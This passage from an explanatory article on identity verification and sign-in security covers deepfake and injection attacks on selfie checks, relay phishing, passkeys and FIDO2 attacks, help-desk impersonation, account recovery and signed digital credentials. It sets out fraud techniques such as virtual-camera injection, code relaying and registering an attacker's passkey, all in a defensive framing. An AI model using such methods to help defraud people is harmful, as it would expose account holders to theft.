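These checks would also turn away roughly 15% of honest applicants on their first attempt. Of the 9,900 honest applicants, the document check would reject 990 and the face match another 89. NIST sets no limit on how many real people a liveness check may reject, but a check at the Rally's 5% threshold would reject about 440 more. Of the 1,080 people the document check would reject in total, 92% are honest, so the bank cannot treat a failure as proof of fraud.

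In practice, the bank will let people try again. If everyone gets three independent attempts at each step, only about 10 honest applicants fail the document check instead of 990. But a criminal's chance of passing the document check rises from 10% to 27%, and of passing the liveness check from 7% to nearly 20%, so about five of the 100 criminals would get an account.

In practice, errors are correlated. An honest applicant with a worn licence may fail every time, and a criminal with an excellent forgery may pass every time. The criminals with the best forged documents may also have the best deepfakes. In the worst case, everyone who can beat the liveness check can also beat the document check, and seven criminals get through on their first attempt.

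| What the 100 criminals do | Accounts opened |
|---|---|
| Imitate a real person, one attempt, independent errors | 0.7 |
| Imitate a real person, three attempts at each step, independent errors | 5.3 |
| Imitate a real person, one attempt, errors overlap completely | 7 |
| Put their own face on the forged document, one attempt | about 10 |
| Put their own face on the forged document, three attempts, independent errors | about 27 |

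The last two rows ignore the few criminals whom the face and liveness checks would reject by mistake, just as they reject some honest applicants. Any other criminal who uses their own face will pass those checks, so the bank can catch them only through its document check and whatever it can learn from official records.

Criminals can also learn from their failures. The 10% limit is an average over the forgeries in a test. If one design in ten passes, its seller will soon attract the most customers, and the share of forgeries that pass could rise well above 10% even if the bank's software doesn't change. Limits on attempts slow this learning, but they also lock out honest people with bad cameras. NIST recommends that organisations offer people who fail an automated comparison a review by a trained person.

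### Injection attacks

In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the researcher Carta explained that good liveness software easily recognises a screen held up to the lens, which encourages criminals to bypass the camera altogether.

The simplest tool is a virtual camera, a program that appears to the computer as a webcam but plays whatever video the user chooses. People use them legitimately to stream games or add backgrounds to video calls. A criminal can play a prepared video of Ana, or film themselves while other software swaps her face onto theirs in real time. Criminals can also run the bank's app in an emulator, which imitates a phone on a computer, or modify a real phone so that the app receives their video instead of the camera's.

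A liveness check still offers some protection, because the injected video has to look alive. But the video lacks screen glare, paper texture and mask edges, which are among the clues the software would otherwise use. Similarly, Das and colleagues note that printing and photographing a forged document leaves traces that an injected image lacks.

NIST's rules on injection apply to all remote proofing that uses document images, face images or video:

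| Defence | How it works | NIST's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Source checks** | look for virtual cameras, emulators and modified phones | shall use controls of this kind |
| **Media forensics** | looks for traces of editing or forgery in every image and video | shall |
| **Protected channel** | encrypts the data and authenticates the server | shall |
| **Random cues** | an agent on a video call asks for unexpected movements, such as passing an object in front of the face | shall, for attended video |
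| **Device attestation or camera authentication** | provides evidence that the device or camera is genuine | should |
| **Generator signatures** | looks for patterns that known AI tools leave behind | should |
| **Human review** | catches errors in the automated analysis | should |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. The organisation must test its forensic software on genuine and forged media, record how many forgeries the software misses, and give relying parties that figure if they ask. A bank that hires a proofing company should ask for it, because the company could meet the requirement with a detector that misses most deepfakes.

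NIST recommends device attestation but does not require it. Attestation works regardless of how realistic the fake is. The bank sends a random challenge, and the phone returns a signed statement that includes the challenge and describes the state of the device and app. The bank checks the signature with a key it trusts, such as the phone maker's. An emulator on a laptop should not have a genuine phone's signing key. Attestation does not show what was in front of the lens, so a criminal can still point an unmodified phone at a screen showing the fake. The liveness check is better suited to that attack. A bank that required attestation would turn away some honest customers with old or unusual devices, and might have to stop accepting applications through a web browser.

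Random cues depend much more on how good face-swapping software is, because they work if the software makes visible mistakes when a hand crosses the face or the head turns sharply. NIST also requires agents to learn the signs of manipulated video, including delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone. Better software will produce fewer of these signs, and an ordinary bad connection can also cause delays and poor synchronisation.

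### Detecting virtual cameras and unnatural motion

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, tried to detect virtual cameras without analysing the picture. Their software runs in a web browser and requests a series of settings from the camera, including odd ones such as an image 11 pixels high or 200 frames a second. It records the settings the camera reports, the settings it actually used and how long each request took. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware. In one pair of examples on the same operating system and browser, a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to carry out four of the six requests.

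They trained and tested their models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The results show how quickly the cost to honest users grows:

| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Even at the most lenient setting, the bank in the example would turn away about 1,450 honest people while stopping 90 of 100 criminals who used virtual cameras. The bank would do better to use the result to decide who gets an extra check, and the researchers recommend combining detection with other defences. They also found that a larger training set noticeably improved performance.

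The mix of devices may inflate the results. The data contain 225 attacks but only nine genuine sessions from Linux computers, so the models may partly have learned to recognise Linux. The method does not cover injection without a virtual camera, and a skilled attacker could falsify the answers to its requests.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) examines the phone's motion instead. People taking a selfie raise the phone, hold it fairly still and lower it again, and its accelerometer records this movement. A phone lying on a table while software plays a deepfake has no such pattern. The researchers recorded 375 selfies by 30 people and trained software to recognise normal motion and flag anything else.

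The most accurate method rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies and accepted an average of 32% of the simulated attacks. It caught every case in which the phone was on a table or mount, and missed 2 of 11 in which someone held the phone in front of another screen. It also missed 14 of 18 recordings with genuine motion in which the researchers had shifted the time of the selfie to imitate a mismatch between video and movement.

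These numbers are too small to estimate how well the method would work for a bank. Everyone used the same phone, sitting down, in a single session, and none of the tests involved real injected video. As Rantahalvari and colleagues acknowledge, a criminal can also easily get round the method by holding a modified phone normally while it replaces the camera's video, because the motion will then be genuine. The method could still catch careless attackers without requiring any extra effort from the user.

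### European tests for injection

Europe has a separate test for these defences, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved for provisional use in October 2024. It covers attacks that replace or alter a face image or other biometric sample before the software extracts the features it will compare.

The specification distinguishes the injection method from the injection instrument. The method is how the attacker gets material into the system, such as through a virtual camera or a modified phone, and the instrument is the material itself, such as a deepfake. A product can therefore resist an attack by blocking the method, detecting the instrument, or both. The laboratory also has to test the product with genuine users, because a product that rejected everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

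CEN's injection attack standard leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107-3, so a product needs both tests. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. A pass therefore does not show that the cryptography behind a device's attestation is sound.

The test matters commercially because of ETSI TS 119 461, *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It covers trust services, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures, and those who check identities on their behalf. According to Rantahalvari and colleagues, the standard has two levels of identity proofing, baseline and extended, and requires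 independent testing of injection defences under CEN/TS 18099. Auditors use the laboratory's reports as evidence, and certification runs on a two-year cycle, according to *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?* by the certification body LSTI. Deepfakes develop quickly, so a certificate near the end of its two years may be based on tests against attacks that criminals have since improved.

Few results from injection tests are public. The identity company iProov reports that testers could not find a successful injection method in a 40-day evaluation, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap*. This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own product. Europe has no test like the Rally for injection, in which many products face the same attacks and the failures are also published.

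### Reading the passport chip

A bank can avoid judging a document's appearance if the document has a chip. Modern passports and some identity cards have a contactless chip that stores the holder's details and portrait, along with the issuing country's digital signature. Ana would hold her passport against her phone, and the bank's software would read the data and check the signature, which would expose any change to the name or portrait. NIST's one-in-ten error limits do not apply to this cryptographic check.

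A signature alone does not show that the original chip is present, because an exact copy of the data has the same signature. Many chips therefore also contain a private key that never leaves them, and can use it to answer a fresh challenge, as Ana's phone does when she signs in. An attacker may still be able to relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and send back its answer. Das and colleagues list relay attacks as a weakness of chip reading, along with the need for a suitable reader. Many applicants also have no document with a chip. Ana's driving licence, like most, lacks one, although a signed digital licence in a wallet app could serve the same purpose.

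Chip reading stops criminals who put their own face on a document with Ana's details, the most successful group in the example. The bank compares the selfie with the portrait that the government signed, and the criminal does not look like Ana. Chip reading helps much less against someone who has stolen her passport and can make a deepfake of her. The passport is genuine, so the bank again depends on the face match, the liveness check and its defences against injection. If all 100 criminals in the example used stolen passports and convincing deepfakes of the owners, about seven would pass a liveness check at NIST's limit on their first attempt. However, they would need to steal 100 passports first, whereas a forged one cost about $15.

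## Signing in and recovering an account

To get into an account that Ana has already opened, a criminal needs only what the bank accepts on its login page, often a password and a six-digit code, rather than her licence or face. Both can be hard to guess. SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of the NIST guidelines, requires a service to disable a sign-in method after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row (Temoshok et al.). Someone guessing a fixed six-digit code therefore has at most a one in 10,000 chance of success, and getting the code from Ana is much easier.

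### How a fake site relays a code

In relay phishing, a fake login page passes whatever the victim types to the real site while it is still valid:

1. Ana follows a link to a copy of her bank's login page and enters her username and password.
2. The criminal's server enters them on the real site.
3. The bank accepts the password and sends Ana a code, as it would if she were signing in herself.
4. The fake page asks for the code. Ana was expecting one, so she types it in, and the server passes it on.
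5. The bank signs in the criminal's computer. Ana sees an error message and decides to try again later.

Making codes expire sooner would not help much, because a code has to last long enough for a slow typist to enter it, and software can relay it in under a second. The bank also cannot tell from the code that anything is wrong, because the code is correct and Ana typed it herself.

NIST counts a method as phishing-resistant only if it protects the user "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in. Typed codes do not qualify. The standard is sensible, given that one in ten trained university staff clicked on an AI-personalised email. NIST also restricts codes sent by text message or phone call, so a service that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users about the risks and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

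### Registering a passkey

Passkeys use WebAuthn, a standard that lets a website request a signature from a browser. The latest version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). A companion protocol connects the browser to whatever holds the key, such as a phone or a USB security key. Together, the standard and the protocol are called FIDO2, after the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

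Suppose the bank's login page is at `login.anabank.example`. The bank chooses `anabank.example` as its site identifier, so that one passkey works across all its pages. Ana signs in and asks to add a passkey:

1. The bank's server sends a random challenge, the site identifier and some account information.
2. The browser checks that the page's address belongs to that site identifier. A site can name its own domain but not a whole ending such as `.com`, which would cover other people's websites.
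3. Ana unlocks her phone's key store with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone generates a new key pair and stores the private key together with the site identifier.
4. The browser writes a short record, the client data, which contains the challenge and the address of the page Ana is on.
5. The phone returns the public key, a label for the new passkey and a hash of the site identifier. A hash is a short digest of a text, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different one.
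6. The server checks the response and stores the public key and label with Ana's account.

According to the software company WorkOS, the server at this stage checks the challenge, the page address, the site identifier hash and the attestation signature, which can show what kind of device made the key.

The bank never receives Ana's fingerprint, and a thief who copied its database would get only public keys, which are useless for signing in.

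### Signing in on the real site and on a copy

When Ana comes back, the server sends a fresh challenge and the browser writes a new record with that challenge and the page's address. Ana unlocks the key, and her phone computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(site identifier) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(client data))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The flags show whether someone touched the device and whether the device checked a PIN or biometric. The counter can help a site detect a copied key, though it stays at zero for many synced passkeys. The server accepts the sign-in only if the challenge is the one it just sent, the address and site identifier hash match its own, and the signature is valid under Ana's stored public key.

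Now suppose Ana gets an excellent phishing email. It mentions the branch she uses and the mortgage she applied for last week, and it links to a perfect copy of the login page at `login.anabank-help.example`. The criminal has the real login page open elsewhere and has obtained a genuine challenge from it. The fake page can try three things:

- **It asks for a passkey for `anabank-help.example`.** Ana's phone has no such passkey, so there is nothing to sign with.
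- **It asks for the passkey for `anabank.example`.** The browser compares this with the page's address and refuses. The phone never receives the request.
- **It persuades Ana to create a new passkey on the fake site.** Her phone generates a new key pair, but the bank has no record of it and rejects its signatures.

| What the bank checks | Sign-in on the real site | Attempt through the copy |
|---|---|---|
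| **Challenge** | the one it sent | the one it sent, relayed |
| **Page address** | `login.anabank.example` | `login.anabank-help.example` |
| **Site identifier hash** | H(`anabank.example`) | H(`anabank-help.example`) |
| **Key** | registered to Ana | missing or unknown |

The criminal can get only the challenge right. Editing the address in the browser's record afterwards would change the record's hash and invalidate the signature. The browser compares addresses, so the check still works even if the look of the page and the email have completely convinced Ana that she is on her bank's website.

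This protection depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it is on. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) altered a test computer so that its browser would trust a false certificate, then redirected its network traffic to their own server. The browser accepted the server as the real site and let the password manager sign a relayed challenge. The researchers used the signed response to sign in as the victim. In a second experiment, they replaced a password manager with a modified version that created keys they already knew.

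Both attacks worked, but they required access to the victim's computer. The relay also required the attacker to be on the same local network. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds. That seems fair, since somebody who can alter Ana's browser could do a lot of damage whatever sign-in method she used.

NIST also recognises a stricter design called channel binding, in which the signature covers the particular encrypted connection as well. US government smart cards work this way. Channel binding would have stopped the relay with the false certificate, because a signature made for Ana's connection to the fake server would not be valid on the attacker's connection to the real one.

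### Synced passkeys and hardware keys

A hardware-bound key stays inside the chip that generated it, in a USB security key or a protected part of a phone or laptop. With a synced passkey, a service such as Apple's or Google's password manager keeps an encrypted copy of the private key in the cloud and syncs it to the user's other devices. Both kinds defeat look-alike sites in the same way.

| | Synced passkey | Hardware-bound key |
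|---|---|---|
| **Where the private key is** | on several devices, with an encrypted copy in the cloud | in one chip |
| **How a criminal might get to use it** | take over the cloud account or one of the devices | steal the device and its PIN, or infect the computer it is connected to |
| **What happens if the user loses the device** | a new device can restore the key | the user needs another key or has to go through recovery |
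| **Highest NIST level** | AAL2 | AAL3 |

NIST added synced passkeys to its guidelines in the 2025 revision. The cloud service must encrypt the keys it stores and protect access to them with two factors. NIST also recommends encrypting them with a secret that the user controls, so that an attacker who breaks into the provider cannot read them without that secret.

A bank receives flags showing whether a passkey can sync and whether it has synced, but it may know almost nothing about the sync provider's security or which devices have copies. Some services also let people share passkeys with family members, so the bank may not be able to tell who is using one.

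Temoshok and colleagues advise agencies not to turn members of the public away because their passkeys are synced or their devices cannot supply an attestation. If turned away, many of those people would go back to text-message codes, which are easier to steal. A criminal can steal a code with a convincing web page, but has to break into a well-defended cloud account to steal a synced passkey.

Synced passkeys satisfy NIST's rules on phishing resistance, but AAL3 prohibits them because their private keys can leave the device. The three levels also set separate limits on how long a sign-in lasts:

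| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing-resistant sign-in** | optional | the service must offer it | everyone must use it |
| **Synced passkeys** | allowed | allowed | prohibited |
| **Maximum time before signing in again** | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| **Maximum time without activity** | no limit | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

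US federal agencies must use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online. They must also require their own staff, contractors and partners, though not the public, to sign in with a phishing-resistant method, even at AAL2.

### How widely people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) has the best public data from companies that run large login systems. It is a confidential survey of nine members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal, all of which had offered passkeys for one to three years. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success* reports that 93% of the companies' accounts could use a passkey and 36% of those, or about a third of all accounts, had one. Passkeys accounted for 26% of sign-ins.

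Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (2025) gives passkeys a 93% sign-in success rate, more than double the rate for other methods, and a 73% reduction in login time. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of passkeys somewhat, because failed password attempts may include bots trying stolen passwords, which should fail. The companies that supplied the data also belong to the group that promotes passkeys, and the index pools their answers, so outsiders can't check how each company counted sign-ins.

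Surveys of users give higher figures. In a FIDO Alliance (2026) survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% said they had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% said they used passkeys regularly when they were available. The group estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use, but one person can easily have a dozen. Dashlane (2026), a password manager company, reports that passkeys make up fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that passkey sign-ins have doubled in Dashlane's data.

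Part of the reason is that most websites do not offer passkeys. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) used software to check the 100,000 most popular websites for signs of passkey support, such as a button on the login page or a call to the browser's WebAuthn functions. It found support on 9,397 sites, about 12% of those it could analyse. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000.

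Many of these sites have no passkey system of their own but offer a button such as "Sign in with Google", and the user may have a passkey at Google. The software also missed some sites that show the option only after the user enters an email address or opens an account. When Bhardwaj and Sastry checked the software against a public directory of 163 sites with passkeys, it found 143 of them.

Governments are beginning to offer passkeys too. The UK is introducing them for the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, its shared login for government services, as Jadhav reports in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026).

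Employers have been slow to give up passwords. Among organisations that have deployed passkeys for staff, 57% still mainly use sign-in methods that criminals can phish, according to the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026). Even among security professionals, 43% still used passwords to log in to work, although 87% knew about passkeys, in a survey by Yubico, which makes security keys, and the login company Okta (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

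None of these figures measures how much passkeys reduce account takeover. For a fair test, researchers would need to compare takeovers among similar customers with and without passkeys, and report whether those with passkeys could still use a password. The case for passkeys therefore rests mainly on how they work and on what researchers have had to do to defeat them.

Account takeover appears to be growing. *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that criminals' revenue from it rose by 417% in a year, according to Report Fraud, the UK's fraud and cybercrime reporting service, and that British police are urging people to use passkeys. An increase that large may partly reflect changes in what people report. The figure also does not show whether passkeys are failing, because most sign-ins still do not use them.

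### Ways around a passkey

The simplest way around a passkey is to ask for a different sign-in method. A fake page can leave out the passkey button, or show an error when Ana presses it, and then ask for her password. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate this attack as easy. It requires neither malware nor physical proximity. They write that every attack they examined requires one or the other, but that is true only of attacks on the passkey itself.

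Registering a passkey may therefore do little for an account's security until the bank stops accepting passwords and codes for that account. Suppose 1,000 customers reach a fake page, and a third of them have passkeys, about the same share as in the Passkey Index. If the bank still accepts passwords and codes from everyone, all 1,000 are exposed. That number falls to about 670 if the bank stops accepting them from customers with passkeys. Without that change, some customers with passkeys may still avoid the scam because they find the request for a password odd or have forgotten theirs, but this is weak protection.

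Turning off passwords is awkward for people who use several devices. WebAuthn lets Ana sign in on a borrowed computer by scanning a QR code with her phone, and a Bluetooth signal confirms that the phone is nearby. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe earlier research in which attackers combined a phishing page with an attack on the Bluetooth connection. This method required no malware on the victim's device, but the attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, so it would not suit a gang that emails thousands of people from another country.

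**Stolen sessions.** After Ana signs in, the bank gives her browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so she does not have to sign in again on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use her account without a passkey, and malware on her computer can copy it however she signed in. Under NIST's recommended limits for AAL2, a thief who stayed active would lose access after 24 hours, which is long enough to empty an account. The bank can reduce the damage by asking for the passkey again before a large payment. A newer technique ties the session to a key on Ana's device, so a copied cookie does not work on another device. NIST mentions this technique but does not require it.

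Criminals can also persuade a user to let them in through a genuine procedure. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes attackers who told people to set up a passkey, tricked them into authorising the attackers' access, and then registered sign-in methods of their own. The request sounds reasonable because many employers are asking staff to set up passkeys.

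A passkey can also help an attacker keep access to an account. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a phishing kit called iAuthFlow V2 can register the attacker's own passkey on a victim's account, and that this passkey still works after the victim changes the password and the service ends all active sessions. Changing the password, the usual advice after a phishing attack, is therefore not enough. The victim also has to check the account's sign-in methods and remove any they do not recognise.

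NIST's rules only partly address this. A user generally has to sign in at AAL2 before adding a passkey that will work at that level. But a password and a typed code meet that requirement, so a criminal who has relayed both can add a passkey. The service must notify the account holder through a separate channel, and this notice may be the victim's best chance to catch the intrusion early. A bank could go further than NIST by requiring an existing passkey before anyone adds another.

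If Ana adds a new device by copying a code from one screen to another, the code must work only once and expire within ten minutes. As with sign-in codes, these limits do not stop a criminal who is talking to Ana while she reads the code out. NIST considers a QR code from a trusted, signed-in page safer because it typically contains the genuine site's address, which makes it harder to send Ana to a fake site.

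**Taking over the synced account.** Someone who gets into the cloud account that stores Ana's passkeys may be able to copy them to a new device and sign in to every site that accepts them. Whether they can depends largely on whether the provider also asks for a secret that only Ana knows, such as the passcode of one of her old devices. NIST identifies the provider's account recovery as a potential weakness. The security of Ana's bank account may then depend on how carefully the provider deals with people who have forgotten their password. Cleaning up is also slow, because Ana can't cancel all her passkeys centrally and has to remove them site by site.

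### Impersonating someone who is locked out

Every service needs a way to let people back in when they lose their phones, and criminals can pretend to be those people. At a large employer, this is often handled by a help desk. A criminal calls, gives an employee's name and perhaps a staff number and a manager's name, and claims to have a new phone and an urgent deadline. If the agent resets the password and registers the new phone, the criminal gets into a genuine account without having to defeat any cryptography. A cloned voice may add little, because the agent has probably never spoken to the employee. Personal details matter more, and criminals can collect those from data breaches and social media.

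In April 2025, criminals broke into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that they got in by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that a third party was involved. Norman gave few details, but press reports said the criminals had tricked an outsourced help desk into resetting a password. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

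A call like this works if the agent has the power to make an exception. Temoshok and colleagues let services offer recovery through a human agent, provided they analyse and document the risk. But for accounts at AAL2, they require the person to complete one of three procedures:

- enter two recovery codes of different kinds
- enter one recovery code and use a remaining sign-in method, such as a password
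- repeat part of the original identity proofing

On a strict reading, an agent may help a caller through one of these checks but may not accept a staff number and a plausible story instead. It is probably safest if the software prevents the agent from registering a new phone until the caller has completed the check. The agent then cannot skip it out of sympathy for a desperate caller or fear of angering a senior manager.

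The rules leave a gap because the second procedure lets someone recover an account with a password and an emailed code, and a fake website can collect both. An account protected by a hardware key at AAL3 has the same recovery options unless the owner went through the strictest identity proofing, IAL3. If the owner did, the service must compare their face or another biometric with the one it collected on site. A company could require hardware keys for every sign-in, and an attacker could still take over an account by phishing a password and an emailed code and entering them on the recovery page.

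### What recovery costs the person who lost the phone

Suppose Ana leaves her phone on a train while travelling. It held her passkeys, her email and her phone number. Each recovery option gives her a different problem:

| Option | NIST's rule | What a criminal needs | Ana's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saved code** | at least 64 random bits, which she stores offline | the paper, or Ana's help | it is in a drawer at home |
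| **Code by text or call** | expires within 10 minutes | control of her number | she needs a replacement SIM |
| **Code by email** | expires within 24 hours | control of her mailbox | her email may also require the lost phone |
| **Code by post** | expires within 21 days in the contiguous US | access to her post | she has to get home and wait for the letter |
| **Trusted contact** | may have an extra 24 hours to pass on a code | the contact's help | she has to reach someone she named earlier |
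| **Repeated proofing** | repeats part of the original check | a way past the document or face check | she needs a camera and perhaps her passport |

Texts, emails and letters all count as the same kind of code, so Ana cannot combine a text and an email to meet the two-code rule. She would also need her saved code or a trusted contact. This is reasonable because one stolen phone often gives access to both texts and email. However, someone with no saved code or trusted contact may have to repeat the identity proofing.

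If the bank kept a good enough picture of Ana's face or document when she opened the account, it can skip the document steps and repeat only the check that she is the same person. This is easier for Ana if she has lost her licence along with her phone, but it also removes an obstacle for a criminal with a good deepfake of her.

Whichever option Ana uses, the bank must send a notice to every email address, phone number and app registered for notices on her account. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the bank must also write to her by post. This stops a criminal who controls one mailbox from deleting the only warning. The notice must explain what to do if she did not make the request.

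A notice is more useful if it arrives before the criminal can act. NIST says that recovery may involve long waits but does not set a minimum, so each service sets its own. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 recovery requests, 10 of them from criminals, and makes everyone wait three days. If 80% of the targeted customers see the notice and object in time, the wait saves eight accounts. The 990 honest customers are locked out for a total of 2,970 days, or about 370 days for each account saved.

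A delay in restoring access may be worth it for a pension fund, where few people need their money this week, but not for the account Ana uses to buy food. A bank could restore small payments immediately and delay only large transfers and changes of address. This would stop a thief from taking most of the money while still letting Ana buy food.

Services can also reduce the number of people who need recovery. NIST recommends that services encourage everyone to register at least two separate ways to sign in. The backup could be a synced passkey on a tablet at home or a second security key, though the second key has to be bought and registered with every service. People whose phone is their only device have fewer options.

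Passkeys may help by reducing the help desk's workload. Companies in the Passkey Index reported up to 81% fewer login-related help-desk incidents, according to Expert Insights. With an 81% drop, the same staff could spend about five times as long on each caller with a login problem.

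## Digital wallets and signed credentials

A wallet replaces the photograph of Ana's driving licence with a credential that carries the licensing agency's signature. The bank's software can check that signature instead of analysing how a document looks, and better image generators do not make the signature easier to forge.

The two most important credential formats are mdoc and SD-JWT. Mobile driving licences use mdoc, which comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines SD-JWT, which comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The two formats encode data differently but hide and reveal facts in nearly the same way. *OpenID4VC High Assurance Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Yasuda, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2025) sets common rules for using either format where high security is needed.

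### How a credential gets into the phone

Suppose Ana asks her licensing agency for a mobile version of her licence:

1. The agency carries out identity proofing. It may ask her to visit an office, or to take a selfie that it compares with the photograph in its own records.
2. Her phone generates a key pair, preferably inside a protected chip, and sends the agency the public key.
3. The agency lists the facts it vouches for, adds Ana's public key and an expiry date, and signs the result.
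4. The wallet stores the signed credential.

The public key in step 3 ties the credential to Ana's phone. A thief who copies the file still lacks the private key, and a bank can ask the phone to prove that it has that key. Fett and colleagues call this key binding.

In SD-JWT, key binding is optional. Without it, anyone who gets a copy of a credential can use it. A website that checked Ana's age could present her credential to a bank and pose as her. A bank that wants key binding must require it every time, because if its software checked the phone's signature only when one was present, a criminal could delete the signature.

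The bank also has to know which issuers to trust. Anyone can generate a key pair, call themselves a licensing agency and sign a licence, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The SD-JWT standard does not define how a relying party such as the bank gets issuers' genuine public keys, so governments and industry bodies have to publish lists of those keys.

### How a bank asks for a credential

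Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0*, define the main protocol for requesting credentials online, usually shortened to OpenID4VP. With an SD-JWT credential, it works roughly like this:

1. The bank's website sends the wallet a request. It contains the facts the bank wants, the bank's identifier and a fresh random challenge.
2. The wallet finds a credential that fits and shows Ana who is asking and for what.
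3. Ana approves the request and unlocks the wallet, for example with a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The wallet selects the requested facts and computes

   *s* = Sign(private key, challenge ‖ bank's identifier ‖ time ‖ H(credential and selected facts))

5. The bank checks the agency's signature with the agency's public key, and *s* with the public key inside the credential. It also confirms that the challenge and identifier are its own.

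The challenge stops a criminal from reusing an old response. The identifier stops a dishonest website from passing Ana's response on to her bank, because the response names the website and not the bank. The hash stops anyone from adding or removing facts in transit.

The bank must run all these checks itself, even if it asked the wallet to return only valid, matching credentials, because the wallet runs on the customer's phone and the customer may be a criminal with a modified app.

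Even a failed request can reveal personal information. Suppose a website asks for a credential only if the holder lives in a certain town. If the wallet immediately reported that nothing matched, the site would learn that the holder lives elsewhere, and it could try other towns until one matched. Terbu and colleagues therefore require wallets to guard against this. They recommend that every request need some action from the user, and that a refusal look the same to the website as a failed match.

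### Proving "over 18" and hiding the rest

If Ana deleted her address from an ordinary signed licence, the signature would no longer be valid. Selective disclosure solves this by having the agency sign a list of digests instead of the facts themselves. For each fact, the agency picks a random number called a salt and computes

digest = H(salt, name, value)

Ana's phone gets the signed list along with the salt, name and value behind each digest. To reveal a fact, the phone sends the bank that fact's salt, name and value, and the bank hashes them and looks for the result in the list. If the phone leaves them out, the bank sees only a digest it cannot interpret.

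The salt prevents guessing. Without it, a laptop could hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. "Over 18" has only two possible values. With the recommended 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 2¹²⁸ salts for each value, which is not feasible. Every fact needs its own salt, because otherwise revealing one fact would expose the salt that protects the others.

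Fett and colleagues include a sample credential for Erika Mustermann, the name on German specimen identity cards. The signed list has 15 digests. This table shows some of the facts, with salts and digests cut to their first four characters:

| Fact | Salt | Digest | Sent to prove "over 18"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family name:** Mustermann | eluV | I00f | no |
| **Birth date:** 12 August 1963 | 6Ij7 | Lai6 | no |
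| **Address:** a street in Cologne | G02N | RTz3 | no |
| **Age group:** six digests, for ages 12, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65 | eK5o | 2r00 | yes |
| **Over 18:** true | OBKl | CVKn | yes |

The "over 18" digest is inside the age group, so Erika's wallet has to send two items. An online shop then does the following:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the list of 15 digests.
2. It hashes the age group, gets 2r00…, and finds that digest in the signed list.
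3. It hashes (OBKl…, "18", true), gets CVKn…, and finds that digest in the age group.
4. It checks the phone's signature on the shop's own challenge.

The shop learns that the issuer vouches for someone over 18 whose key is on this phone. It does not learn her name, address or birth date, or even whether she is over 65. If a 17-year-old changed "false" to "true" in their own credential, the digest would no longer match the list.

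A mobile driving licence works the same way. The agency signs a list of digests, each computed from a random value and the name and content of one field. The standard also defines yes-or-no fields for age, such as "over 18" and "over 21".

The issuer has to work out each yes-or-no answer in advance. A car rental company wanting proof that Erika is over 25 would have to ask for her age or birth date, because her credential has no entry for being over 25. Someone who turns 18 next week will need an updated credential.

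The number of digests stays visible and may show how many nationalities someone has, so issuers can add decoy digests that correspond to nothing. Fett and colleagues forbid issuers from letting people hide facts that determine whether a credential is valid, because otherwise someone with an expired credential could leave out the expiry date. The public key and the issuer's signature are also visible and can let websites recognise a returning visitor, a privacy problem that needs other techniques.

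An "over 18" proof also shows nothing about who is holding the phone. A 15-year-old who knows a parent's PIN can pass the check.

### What a criminal still needs

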